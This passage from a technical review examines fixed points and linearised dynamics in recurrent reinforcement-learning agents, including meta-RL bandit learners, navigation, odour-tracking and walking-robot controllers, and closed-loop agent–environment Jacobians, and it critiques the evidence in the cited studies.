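To find fixed points, the researchers held the condition signal on, set all other inputs to zero, and minimised the speed at which the network's state changed, starting from 2,000 states the agent had visited. The agent with a discount factor of 0.95 had more unstable fixed points in the change-point condition than in the oddball condition. The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 had fewer in both conditions. Across the four settings, the number of unstable fixed points rose and fell roughly as performance did. The difference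 in stable fixed points between the two conditions stayed close to zero.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that good agents use the unstable directions to amplify a large miss when it matters. This is plausible, because a small push can move a state near an unstable point a long way, but the evidence is weak. They correlated the difference in unstable fixed points between the two conditions with the difference in how strongly the agent followed its errors. For three of the four settings the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2, so the fixed points accounted for at most 4% of the variation in behaviour. For the noise setting it was near zero.

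The paper also measures whether the state near an unstable fixed point moves along that point's most unstable direction. It describes the distribution of alignments as heavy-tailed, meaning that strong alignments are common. However, the reported excess kurtosis is more negative for the well-performing agents than for the shuffled controls, which by the usual convention indicates lighter tails. This statistic does not establish that the unstable points steer the agent.

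Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. A weaker learning signal also slows training, so a network may have few unstable fixed points because it has learned less. If the inputs code positions from 0 at the left edge, setting them to zero places both the bucket and the last bag at that edge, which is rare in real trials. The agents might have different fixed points under typical inputs.

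The comparison with people also gave mixed results. Among 102 patients and 32 controls, patients moved the bucket less than controls after change points, but their tendency to move it too much after oddballs was not statistically significant.

### How a network can learn with fixed weights

The helicopter agent's weights don't change after training, yet it still learns where the helicopter is. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) lists three ingredients: a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, a series of related tasks, and inputs that include the agent's previous action and reward. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that slow learning in the weights produces an agent that quickly learns a new task of the same kind with its weights fixed.

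The standard example is a bandit, a choice between options, or arms, that pay out with unknown probabilities. A simple learner stores an estimated value Q for an arm and updates it after each reward r:

Q' = Q + α(r − Q) = (1 − α)Q + αr

Because α is constant, a recurrent unit with fixed weights can carry out this rule, with Q as its hidden state and r as its input. If the arm pays the same reward every time, the fixed point is Q = r and the eigenvalue is 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the time constant is 9.5 trials. Psychologists' learning rate is thus a property of the dynamics around a fixed point. With two arms, the agent updates only the value of the arm it chose. The other value does not change, which gives an eigenvalue of 1 and a line of fixed points.

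A Bayesian learner instead stores the probability p that arm A is the better one. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 70% of the time, the worse one 30%, and the arms swap roles with 2% probability on each trial. If A gives a reward every time, p approaches about 0.966. It never reaches 1, because the arms might just have swapped.

The two learners respond differently to an unexpected reward. If the Bayesian learner is nearly sure that B is better (p = 0.034) and A then gives a reward, p rises by only 0.06, compared with 0.19 if it had started undecided at 0.5. The value learner, by contrast, makes its largest update when a reward is least expected. Both rules will find the better arm, so an analyst has to look at how an agent's state changes to tell which rule it uses.

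*Learning Not to Learn* (2020) found that a trained agent might not learn within an episode. Its LSTM agents were trained on two-armed bandits that differed in payoff uncertainty and number of trials. When exploring was worthwhile, the hidden state converged to one of two fixed points, depending on which arm was better. When it was not, the agent always chose the arm with the known payoff and had clearly different recurrent dynamics.

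Whether the state of such an agent implements a learning algorithm is disputed. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) argues that the state only represents a belief about which task the agent is facing. The paper compares a standard meta-RL agent with one designed to be unable to implement a learning algorithm, and finds similar learning curves and final behaviour. But its example environments contain only two possible tasks. In its bandit, one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, so a single pull identifies the task. Similar behaviour in such a setting can't show which account is right, and a Bayesian update over tasks is itself a way of learning from experience.

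### Phase portraits of tiny networks

For very small networks, an analyst can plot the whole update instead of searching for fixed points. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) does this for GRUs of one to four units. The researchers trained most of these networks to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice, so the networks are not agents, and their fixed points describe the animal's behaviour rather than a solution the network learned from reward.

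In one of the tasks, reversal learning, an animal chooses between options A and B, and the one that pays more often changes without warning. Ji-An and colleagues describe the state by the logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. They plot the change in the logit over one trial against its current value, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. A fixed point for a given input lies where its curve crosses zero. The curves of a simple value learner with one variable and those of a Bayesian learner cross zero in different places:

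| Trial repeated many times | Value learner ends at | Bayesian learner ends at |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen, rewarded | Preference for A | Preference for A |
| A chosen, unrewarded | Indifference | Preference for B |
| B chosen, rewarded | Preference for B | Preference for B |
| B chosen, unrewarded | Indifference | Preference for A |

A one-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices looked more like the value learner. Unrewarded trials moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. Its curves also had features that the standard models lack, such as a bend, which means the learning rate depended on the current preference.

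These fixed points show which way each outcome pushes the animal's preference, not where the animal settles, because long runs of the same outcome are rare. Even an animal that always picks an option that is rewarded 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of ten rewards in a row.

The researchers plotted how the two-unit network's state changed as arrows on a plane. After unrewarded trials, the arrows led to the diagonal, where both options have equal value, so the value of an unrewarded choice moved towards the value of the alternative rather than towards zero. To test this rule, they added it to an ordinary value-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than versions in which values fade to zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is stronger evidence than the plot alone because the rule also works outside the network in which they found it.

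Networks this small predicted the animals' choices better than every classical model with the same number of variables, and larger networks did no better. The small networks needed more data than the classical models, between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal. People did more complex tasks, and the networks that best fit their choices had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot. To interpret people's choices, Ji-An and colleagues used networks with three or four variables and approximated how those variables changed from one trial to the next with a linear regression.

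### Agents trained for reward

Ji-An and colleagues also applied the method to a meta-RL agent trained to maximise reward. In its task, each of two actions usually leads to its own second state but sometimes to the other one. The two states give reward with different probabilities, which occasionally swap. Earlier work had measured how often such agents repeat an action and concluded that they use model-based reinforcement learning, which combines learned values of the two states with knowledge of where each action leads. But the agent's plot of logit changes looked like that of a Bayesian learner with one variable. It also differed from the plots for animals doing the same task, so an agent that solves a task well isn't necessarily a good model of how an animal solves it.

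The agent matched the Bayesian learner only approximately. In the Bayesian model, the current logit and input determine the change in the logit. In the agent, the same logit and input led to a range of changes, which appeared as parallel curves, because the hidden state also retained some of the history of inputs. When the logit stops changing, other parts of the hidden state may still be changing and can affect later choices, so the agent is not necessarily at a fixed point.

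The training objective may also affect the dynamics. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* trained networks to imitate the outputs of a Bayesian observer and found activity that kept changing during parts of a trial. It contrasts these networks with an earlier one that learned a similar task directly, behaved like a Bayesian observer, and had a line attractor. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differed and the newer study did not analyse its networks' dynamics in depth.

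Several recent studies describe attractor-like activity without searching for fixed points. In *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices*, Price, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 400 agents to inflate balloons, earning more for larger balloons but nothing for ones that popped. Each series of 50 balloons had its own average popping size, which the agent had to infer. In about 57% of the agents, the activity for different series clustered near the two ends of an axis that represented balloon size. Compared with a cautious group that made up 15% of the agents, these agents inflated small balloons less and large ones more, and they scored higher.

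Two clusters could mean two attractors, one for "small" and one for "large". They could also arise if a single attractor moves as the inputs change, or if the state never settles within a trial. Price and colleagues analysed the shape of the trajectories, which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A fixed-point search with the input held constant, started from states in both clusters, could distinguish them.

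Disturbing the network's state is another way to test for a second attractor. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* studied a trained network that represents a future path, using a case where two good paths had similar value. A strong push towards part of the alternative path made the network represent that whole path. When the push ended, the network returned to its original choice, but a hand-built network with true attractors stayed with the alternative. The paper concludes that the trained network had only one stable fixed point. The test supports that conclusion for these two paths, but it can't rule out attractors that the push did not reach.

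## Agents that navigate and walk

An agent that moves through a building or walks on four legs receives a different observation at almost every time step, partly because of its own movement, so no single input, held constant, represents its situation well. Four studies published between 2020 and 2023 still looked for fixed points in such agents. The fixed points explained most in the simplest environment, a small square arena.

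### Position and landmarks in a square arena

The arena study is Tie Xu and Omri Barak's *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors*. Their agent moves on a 15-by-15 grid and sees only the eight squares around it, so most places look the same. A reward lies in one of two places, and a separate input indicates which. To reach it, the agent must work out where it is from the walls it has touched and the moves it has made since. Its memory is a tanh network of 512 units.

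Xu and Barak trained their networks in two stages. In the first, the agent wandered at random while they adjusted the recurrent weights so that a readout could decode particular information from the hidden state. This was mainly the agent's position for the networks they call PosNets, and the last wall the agent had touched for MemNets. A third group, the RandNets, skipped this stage and kept random weights. In the second stage, they trained only the readout, using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible move.

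To find slow points, the researchers held the input from the previous move at its average and let recorded states settle for a limited number of steps. A PosNet's states slowed down on four roughly flat sheets, one for each wall the agent might have touched last, and the position on a sheet corresponded to the agent's position in the arena. A MemNet's states slowed down at four separate points, one for each wall. A RandNet showed no slow points.

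These structures suit what each network had to store. On a sheet, the network can keep a position up to date by shifting its state slightly with each move, in any direction. Separate attractors can store which wall is which and correct small errors, but they cannot also store coordinates.

The researchers then tested the networks on seven versions of the task. The table gives scores for the three networks whose slow points they examined and for a fourth that combines a PosNet with a MemNet. A score near 1 means the agent is about as fast as a reference strategy that first visits a corner to find out where it is. Each start from which the agent fails to reach the reward within 120 steps counts as −1.

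| Version of the task | PosNet | MemNet | RandNet | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arena | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Random holes | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Bar across the arena | 0.73 | −0.94 | −0.15 | 0.76 |
| Wall colour shows where the reward is | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| Arena stretched horizontally | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Arena stretched vertically | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.17 | 0.59 |
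| Arena stretched both ways | −0.36 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

The MemNet agent follows a sequence of moves triggered by the walls it meets. A bar in the arena can disrupt this sequence, whereas an agent that tracks its position can walk around the bar because the reward's coordinates have not changed. Stretching the arena changes the reward's coordinates but not its place relative to the walls, so the sequence still works.

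The match between attractors and scores is only approximate. The same PosNet that fails when the arena is stretched in both directions does very well when it is stretched only horizontally. Five MemNets trained with the same settings scored between −0.07 and 0.65 in the arena stretched in both directions. The one that scored −0.07 was also the only one with a positive score on the bar task, so it behaved more like a PosNet.

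We can't tell whether that network also had a PosNet's sheets, because Xu and Barak examined the slow points of only three networks in detail. For the rest, they used a faster method, moving the agent through an endless arena with a single wall and calculating how much of the variation in the hidden state came from the agent's position and how much from the wall's identity. These two quantities correlated with the task scores, but they don't describe attractors.

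The researchers chose the settling time, in steps, that made the settled states best predict the agent's position or last wall on new trajectories. The slow points encode this information partly because of that choice, but the choice does not explain why they form sheets in one network and isolated points in the other.

Changing the weights gives stronger evidence that pre-training matters. Pre-training changed the recurrent weights mostly along a few directions, and when Xu and Barak removed the five strongest components of this change, the networks performed about as well as RandNets on every task. But this removes the attractors along with everything else pre-training added, so it doesn't show that the attractors themselves produce the behaviour. A RandNet can score 0.89 in the basic arena without any slow points.

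The attractors in this study come from the pre-training goals, not from reward. Two networks trained only by reinforcement learning scored 0.89 and 0.67 in the basic arena and did well with obstacles, but scored −0.16 and −0.62 when the arena was enlarged in both directions. Xu and Barak conclude that a single network has to trade one kind of memory against the other. Their combined network avoids this trade-off by running a PosNet and a MemNet side by side. A second layer estimates which is currently more reliable and uses that network's move.

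### Memory in agents that search homes

Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained agents to find an object of a given kind, such as a chair, in three-dimensional scans of homes the agents had not seen before. The agent has a colour and depth camera, a sensor for its position relative to the start, and a map of object labels for the current view. It has 500 steps to stop within a metre of the object. The best version succeeded in 24.5% of test episodes, while the best earlier method in the comparison succeeded in 17.9%.

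The agent's memory consists of six GRUs of 196 units each. All receive the same encoded observation, but each has its own auxiliary task, an extra prediction it learns alongside the reward. Three modules predict observations 4, 8 or 16 steps ahead. Two infer which actions the agent took between two observations. The sixth module's task, coverage prediction, is to estimate how many new areas the agent will enter in each of the next 16 steps, which ideally requires remembering every place the agent has been. A further layer computes a weighted sum of the six hidden states, and the policy uses it to choose an action.

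No module receives another's state, so Ye and colleagues could analyse each one separately. They took 10,000 hidden states from 300 episodes, held the input at the average encoded observation, and used gradient descent to find points where the state barely moved. They kept points with a displacement below 4 × 10⁻⁷, a strict limit close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic for a network of this size. Even along a direction with λ = 0.999, such a point lies within about 0.0004 of a true fixed point.

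At 50 of these points per module, the researchers computed the Jacobian and counted the eigenvalues with time constants above 10 steps. They call this count the memory span. The name is misleading because the span is a number of directions, not a length of time, and it includes directions of slow growth as well as slow decay.

The comparison covered six agents that differed in whether they could tilt the camera, which reward they learned from at the end of training, and whether one of the auxiliary tasks was missing. The order of the modules by span was much the same in all six. Coverage prediction had the largest span, followed by modules without an auxiliary task, which only three of the agents had, and then by the other tasks. The span therefore depends on what a module has to predict, not just on chance differences between training runs.

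The positions of the fixed points were much less informative. They spread over about 20 dimensions, and their layout differed between modules and between agents. Ye and colleagues could not identify any line, ring or sheet among them. They suggest that the task is too complex for such simple shapes and that training had not finished. One module had only a single distinct fixed point, which was not purely an attractor.

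The choice of input may also contribute. The average observation combines views of different rooms and searches for 21 kinds of object, so the agent never receives it. It also includes a signal that the goal is partly in view. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with that signal set to zero, but this corrects only one of the ways the average differs from a real observation.

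The span also doesn't show what a module stores. Using linear readouts, Ye and colleagues could roughly recover how much time had passed and the largest view of the goal so far. They found almost no trace of which room the agent was in or how long it had spent in its current area, even in the coverage module. Many of the counted directions decay too quickly to be much use for storing such facts anyway. A mode with a time constant of 10 steps keeps less than 1% of a deviation after 50 steps, and an agent may take longer than that to return to a room.

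Ye and colleagues also tried to correct a fault by changing the time stored in the hidden state. Their agents sometimes saw the goal early, walked past it and kept exploring, perhaps because there was time left to collect rewards for visiting new areas. The researchers set the stored time close to the end of the episode, but could not fix the fault this way without making the agent worse overall.

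### From memory span to generalisation

Ye and colleagues also explain why auxiliary tasks help an agent in new buildings. When the span is smaller, the state decays quickly along more directions. They argue that this favours lower-dimensional trajectories, and that low-dimensional dynamics generalise better. On this view, most auxiliary tasks reduce overfitting by shrinking the span.

The paper's own scores give little support to the idea that a small span makes an auxiliary task useful. Coverage prediction gave a larger span than having no auxiliary task, so by this reasoning removing it should not have lowered success in buildings outside the training set. But success there fell from 34.4% to 32.4%. Removing each of the two tasks about the agent's actions lowered it less, to 34.1% and 33.7%, although these tasks produced smaller spans. None of the three drops is larger than the 95% intervals,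 which are about two points either way, so the scores can't reliably rank the tasks.

An agent with no auxiliary tasks scored 30.4%. This is a clearer drop, but the agent also used one GRU of 512 units as its memory instead of six smaller ones. The paper compares scores in training and new buildings only for agents with auxiliary tasks, so the agent without them might have done worse because it learned more slowly, not because it overfitted more.

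The link between the span and the dimension of the trajectories is uncertain too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that changing observations can push the state along many directions even if the state decays quickly along all of them. The spans grew during training, and the agents began to overfit moderately once their success rate passed 50%. This timing fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit an explanation based on anything else that grows during training.

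Agents that could tilt the camera spent most of their steps facing the floor, although they could have seen distant objects by looking ahead. Ye and colleagues also propose that the floor provides a simpler input, which keeps the recurrent dynamics smooth and makes memories easier to hold.

With correct object labels, the tilting agent found the object in 58.0% of episodes in new buildings, compared with 43.3% for an agent that could only look ahead. When a separate network predicted the labels, which then flickered from frame to frame, the tilting agent's success rate fell to 30.8% and the other agent's to 34.4%. The researchers think the tilting agent had never needed to learn to filter noisy views.

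They also found that sharp changes in the observations coincided with sharp changes in the hidden state, in every module except coverage prediction. We would expect this of any network that takes in its input, so it doesn't show that agents look down to protect their memory. A more direct test would force the agent to look ahead and measure how much faster it forgets. Fixed points under the average observation can't confirm or rule out the proposal, which is about the effect of changing inputs.

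### Tracking an odour

An agent that tracks an odour has much simpler inputs, but they are just as changeable. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, trained simulated insects to find the source of an odour carried by wind. The agent senses the local odour concentration and the wind relative to its own heading, and controls its turning and speed. The odour arrives in separate puffs, so the agent often smells nothing even near the plume, and the wind may change direction several times.

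Singh and colleagues trained 14 agents and analysed the best five. Each agent had a 64-unit tanh network that updated 25 times per second, in episodes of up to 12 seconds. An agent's behaviour depended mainly on how long ago it last smelled the odour. As long as it met a puff at least every half-second, it flew along the plume towards the source. After about half a second without odour, it made large movements, usually across the wind. After more than about a second, it circled or weaved from side to side.

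The researchers report that they looked for fixed points and found none. In four of the five agents, the hidden state moved through a funnel-shaped region while the agent tracked the plume and around a loop when the agent was lost, with no clear structure in between. They conclude that methods based on fixed points do not apply to dynamics of this kind.

The networks must nevertheless have fixed points, because by Brouwer's theorem a tanh network has at least one for every constant input. The search may have failed to converge, or the fixed points may lie far from the states the agent visits. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the paper's methods section does not give the search's constant input or tolerance. Even a successful search might not have explained much, because the wind and odour readings usually change before the state can settle.

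Linearising the network along the agent's path was more informative. At each step of six episodes, Singh and colleagues computed the Jacobian and converted its stable eigenvalues to time constants, then averaged these over the steps. The results for the five agents, in steps of 0.04 seconds, were:

| Agent | Longest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.5 | 81.5 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 95.7 | 61.7 | 16.6 |
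| 3 | 56.5 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 86.4 | 51.8 | 15.1 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 8.6 |

Each agent thus had one or two slow modes, lasting up to about five seconds, and many that faded within half a second. Separately, the researchers found that the hidden state contained a running average of odour concentration over the last 6 to 12 steps and a less accurate one of how often the agent had met odour over the last 40 to 62 steps. A single decaying mode can compute such an average, so the fast and slow modes could plausibly store them. The researchers did not match modes to averages, which would require the left eigenvectors.

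The researchers calculated the time constants from Jacobians computed with the wind and odour inputs set to zero, although the simulated wind always blows at 0.5 metres per second. In a tanh network, the input affects the Jacobian by moving each unit to a flatter or steeper part of its curve, so the time constants may be different when the network receives the wind input. Also, if the slow direction changes from one step to the next, the average of the time constants at separate steps is not the lifetime of a memory.

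The agents' behaviour is independent evidence that some longer memory is useful. Singh and colleagues compared their recurrent agents with networks that had no recurrence but received the last 2 to 12 observations. The recurrent agents did better in every kind of plume, and their advantage was greatest when the wind changed direction. For the networks without recurrence, receiving more past observations helped most in the harder plumes.

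In an earlier preprint, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) also measured how quickly the hidden state moved between its two main regions. In four of the five agents, the hidden state took longer to reach the "lost" region after the agent left the plume than to reach the "tracking" region after the agent entered it. Real flies show a similar asymmetry, taking about twice as long to start searching across the wind after losing an odour as to start flying upwind after finding one.

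A slowly fading memory of recent odour would explain the delay, since a single puff can change the state at once but a lack of odour becomes informative only with time. The loop in the hidden state is harder to interpret because an agent that circles senses the wind from a steadily rotating direction. This rotation could drive the state around a loop even if the network would settle at a fixed point under any constant wind.

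### The fixed points of a walking robot

Walking also produces a loop in the hidden state. *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) found fixed points in a walking agent and compared those of a robust controller with those of a fragile one. Both controllers drive a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot with 12 joint motors. An encoder processes speed commands and body and joint readings, then passes the result to an LSTM with 128 cells.

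The two controllers differ in how far back training traces the cause of an error. The limit was 16 steps (320 milliseconds) for the robust controller, LSTM16, and 4 steps (80 milliseconds) for the fragile one, LSTM4. Both networks can carry information for longer, but training does not directly teach them to.

Rush and colleagues tested the controllers by pushing the robot sideways for 100 or 200 milliseconds as it walked. LSTM16 reliably recovered from forces of up to 3.5 times body weight in one direction and 3 times in the other, while LSTM4's limits were 2.5 and 1.5. Training for both LSTMs included random pushes, but only up to 0.23 times body weight along each axis. A controller without recurrence did better than LSTM4, and when all three were trained without pushes, it did better than both LSTMs, so recurrence alone does not make a robot harder to knock over.

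To find the fixed points, the researchers started from random states, set the input to zero and used gradient descent. They found:

| Controller | Attractors | Marginally stable points | Saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM16 (robust) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| LSTM4 (fragile) | 2 | 1 | 4 |

In LSTM16, the saddle lies between the two attractors, and its single unstable direction points towards them. The one-unit agent also has two resting states with a boundary between them, but LSTM16 has this arrangement in a 256-dimensional space. All three fixed points lie in the middle of the loop that the state follows when the robot walks. LSTM4's attractors lie farther from the centre of its loop.

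With no sensory input and a command to stay in place, the LSTM16 robot stood almost still, but the LSTM4 robot kept stepping on the spot. Rush and colleagues attribute the stepping to LSTM4's more complicated set of fixed points.

The researchers partly acknowledge a problem with this explanation. The encoder has biases, so the standing robot's LSTM does not receive the zero input used in the search, and its actual input could move the fixed points or change their number. Rush and colleagues expect that both robots would settle at an attractor and stand still if the encoder had no biases. If so, the stepping depends on the encoder's output as well as on the fixed points they found. Repeating the search with the encoder's actual output held constant would show whether LSTM4 still has an attractor with that input.

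The small number of networks is a more serious limitation. The 20,400 push trials were repeated runs of only six trained networks, and the fixed-point comparison used two. Another network trained in the same way as LSTM4 might have three fixed points, or ten. The training limit may also affect robustness and the number of saddles separately. A convincing comparison would need many networks of each kind and a test of whether the number of saddles predicts robustness among networks trained with the same limit.

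In the helicopter task of Kumar and colleagues, the best-performing agents tended to have more unstable fixed points, so saddles may not make controllers fragile in general. The two fixed-point searches also may not be comparable, because Rush and colleagues started from random states and Kumar and colleagues started from states the agent had visited.

The fixed points also do not explain the walking rhythm. Without input, the state of LSTM16 spirals into one of the two attractors and stays there, but during walking it keeps going around them. The rhythm therefore depends on the input to the LSTM, which includes feedback from the moving legs. Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, by contrast, oscillated under a constant input.

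For this reason, Rush and colleagues also disturbed the hidden state of LSTM16 as the robot walked at 2 metres per second. They first identified the directions in which the state varies most during walking. A push along the direction with the most variation had the largest effect and spread to other directions, but the state returned to its usual loop within half a gait cycle. This push made the robot's steps come earlier or later if it pointed along the state's direction of movement at that moment, but had almost no effect if it pointed across it. A push along the direction with the fourth-most variation had little effect even when it pointed along the movement.

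These tests run with the robot's body in the loop, so unlike the fixed points, they describe the controller in normal use. They show that the network corrects most errors in its state quickly and that only a few directions matter for the gait. They don't explain why LSTM16 recovers from stronger pushes than LSTM4, because the study describes the tests only for LSTM16.

One possible explanation is that LSTM16 can keep track of a push while it lasts. A push of 100 milliseconds fits within LSTM16's training limit but exceeds LSTM4's. In the trials that Rush and colleagues compared, the acceleration of the robot's body stayed shifted until the push ended. The robot has no sensor for acceleration, but its hidden state also departed clearly from its usual course, so the hidden state may contain this information. Rush and colleagues note that they would need to decode the accelerations from the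 hidden state to confirm this. The abstract also reports that fragile robots continue to walk when the recurrent state is set to zero, which would suggest that they rely less on memory, but the results section contains no such experiment.

### Work from 2026

Two more recent studies approach embodied agents without searching for the fixed points of the network alone. Leeftink and colleagues, who argue that the hidden state should track how the value of a situation changes with the state of the world, tested this on walking tasks that included two humanoid robots, the H1 and the Berkeley humanoid. Their theory also specifies what the readout should do with this information. In the notation of control theory, it should choose the action a that minimises

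c(s, a) + p · g(s, a)

Here s is the state of the body and its surroundings, c is the immediate cost, g is the rate at which the action changes s, and p is the gradient of the expected future cost. The hidden state supplies p. For example, if leaning further to the left would soon raise the cost, p is large in that direction, and the readout favours actions that move the body to the right.

Leeftink and colleagues also devised a training signal that pulls the policy's hidden state towards the gradient computed by the critic, the network that estimates value. After this training, the policies improved, and their hidden states contained information about p that a linear readout could not recover from the environment's state.

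This suggests what certain directions in the hidden state might mean. Rush and colleagues could identify those directions only by how much the state varies along them. If a push shifts the hidden state of a robot trained this way, an analyst could interpret the shift as changing which posture or speed errors matter most. The theory does not predict how many fixed points such a controller should have or how stable they should be.

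The other study, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats the agent and its environment as a single system and finds limit cycles in agents that solve mazes and play video games.

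## When actions shape the next input

Holding the input fixed ignores how the agent's actions change what it observes next. Suppose a robot's recurrent network has a fixed point when the camera shows a doorway, but in that state the robot drives forward. The image then changes, so the hidden state does not stay at that point. Even when the robot and its surroundings would both stay still, holding the input fixed can lead to the wrong conclusion about stability, because a small deviation in the hidden state changes the action, which changes the next observation and, in turn, the hidden state. To include these effects, the analyst has to treat the agent and its environment as one system.

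### The joint Jacobian

Let s be the state of the environment, such as the position and velocity of a robot's body. The state of the whole system is the pair (s, h), and one step is

s' = G(s, a(h))

h' = f(h, x(s))

G is the environment's update rule, a(h) is the action that the readout picks, and x(s) is the input that the recurrent unit receives when the environment is in state s. A joint fixed point is a pair (h, s) that both the agent's update rule and G leave unchanged. Its h is also a fixed point of the agent alone when the input is held at x(s). A fixed point of the agent alone often doesn't give a joint fixed point, because the environment's state may keep changing even when h does not.

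The Jacobian of the whole system has four blocks:

| | Per small change in s | Per small change in h |
|---|---|---|
| Change in next s | The environment's own dynamics, ∂G/∂s | The agent's influence through its action, (∂G/∂a)(∂a/∂h) |
| Change in next h | The environment's influence through the observation, B(∂x/∂s) | The agent's own Jacobian, J |

Open-loop analysis uses only J. If either influence block is zero, the eigenvalues of J are also eigenvalues of the whole system. Otherwise, stability depends on all four blocks.

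If an agent in a maze always makes its preferred move, a small enough change in h does not change the move. The agent's influence block is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the loop matters only when a deviation is large enough to change a move.

### An agent that steadies a falling pole

The smallest example has one number for the agent and one for the environment:

h' = 0.5h + s

s' = 1.1s − kh

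Suppose s is the lean of a pole, which grows by 10% per step if nothing opposes it. The agent keeps a fading sum of recent leans in h and uses it to push against the lean with strength k. The agent's own eigenvalue is 0.5 for every k, which gives a time constant of 1.4 steps. If the analyst holds s at 1, h settles at 2 within a few steps, also for every k.

The joint Jacobian is [[1.1, −k], [1, 0.5]], and its eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.6λ + 0.55 + k = 0. Both are smaller than 1 in magnitude only if k is between 0.05 and 0.45:

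| k | Eigenvalues of the pair | What the pole does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 and 0.5 | Falls |
| 0.07 | 0.94 and 0.66 | Returns upright without swinging |
| 0.3 | Complex, magnitude 0.92 | Swings with a period of about 12 steps and settles |
| 0.5 | Complex, magnitude 1.02 | Swings more and more widely |

When k is too large, the agent overcorrects because h still contains the pole's earlier leans. At k = 0.3, deviations decay with a time constant of 12 steps, more than eight times the agent's own. The swinging comes from the interaction between the agent and the pole, since neither oscillates by itself.

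When k is exactly 0.05, one eigenvalue is 1, and every combination of s and h with h = 2s is a fixed point. The agent pushes just hard enough to hold the pole at its current lean, and that lean maintains h. Together, the agent and pole have a line attractor and can store any lean indefinitely, although the agent alone loses this information within a few steps.

An unstable fixed point in the agent also doesn't prove that the agent will leave it, because the agent's actions change its input. With h' = 1.2h + s and s' = 0.5s − kh, the agent's own eigenvalue is 1.2, so its fixed point is unstable under any held input. Yet the combined system is stable for k between 0.1 and 0.4.

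### Learning inside the loop

In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) used the joint eigenvalues to explain how a recurrent agent learns. The agent must push a mass along a line to a target and keep it there. Its network has 100 tanh units, receives the position of the mass but not its velocity, and outputs a force. Each episode lasts 50 steps.

One network learned by controlling the mass. An identical copy learned open-loop, by imitating the outputs of an already trained network on random inputs, so its own outputs never affected the inputs it received. Both ended up controlling the mass about equally well. But partway through training, the copy became much worse at controlling the mass while still getting better at imitation. Over all of training, its imitation error fell about tenfold, while its error in controlling the mass fell about 10,000-fold.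 Differences in output that barely change the imitation error can determine whether the mass stays near the target.

The network that controlled the mass learned in three stages. In the first, it pushed the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target. The recurrent weights were still small, so activity in the network alone faded almost immediately and showed no sign of instability, but the network and mass together were unstable. In Ger and Barak's simplified linear version, the main eigenvalues of this joint system are 1 ± √σ, where σ measures how well the output weights align with the input weights. Training makes σ slightly negative. If σ is −0.04, for example, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with a magnitude of 1.02. The mass then swings around the target, and the swings grow 2.7-fold over a 50-step episode, which may be tolerable. Over 500 steps they would grow about 18,000-fold.

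In the second stage, the error hardly fell while the recurrent weights changed. The network was learning to estimate velocity from successive positions, and the stage ended when the largest joint eigenvalues dropped below 1 in magnitude. Ger and Barak attribute the delay to two conflicting goals. Improving control over the first few steps pushes these eigenvalues away from stability, while improving it over the long run pulls them back. When they trained copies of one network on episodes of different lengths, short episodes pushed the eigenvalue away from stability and long ones brought it closer, as predicted. In the third stage, control became fast and the swinging stopped.

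The theory assumes a linear network with very simple recurrent weights, but the tanh networks went through the same stages. Networks trained to follow a moving target also improved in steps, learning the slow components of the motion before the fast ones. Ger and Barak have not tested sparse rewards, which are common in reinforcement learning.

Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, followed agents' fixed points during training. Their 64-unit tanh agents learned to balance a pendulum upright through reinforcement learning. In agents that observed only the angle, the hidden states came to form a ring on which position represented the angle. A stable fixed point for the upright pendulum appeared early and moved towards the matching part of the ring. An unstable fixed point for the hanging pendulum appeared later.

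The physical pendulum has the opposite arrangement: it is unstable when upright and stable when hanging. The pole example also pairs an unstable environment with a stable agent. That pair is stable only for some values of k, but the agent's own fixed point has the same eigenvalue whatever k is. The arrangement that Huang and colleagues found is therefore compatible with good control but doesn't establish it. The equations of a pendulum are known, so an analyst could check by computing the joint eigenvalues at both positions.

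Across five training runs, the agents earned more reward when the stable point was closer to its final position. But reward and this distance both change during training, so their correlation does not show that one causes the other. The agents' longest time constants first rose and then fell, which Huang and colleagues interpret as gathering information widely and then keeping only what the task needs. These time constants describe the agent alone, so they do not show how long the agent and pendulum together preserve a deviation.

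### A repeating trajectory as a fixed point

Many agents never come to rest, but an analyst can still use fixed-point methods if their trajectory repeats. Suppose the inputs repeat every T steps, and let F₀, F₁ and so on be the updates under each input in turn. The map over one whole period is

S(h) = F_{T−1}(… F₁(F₀(h)) …)

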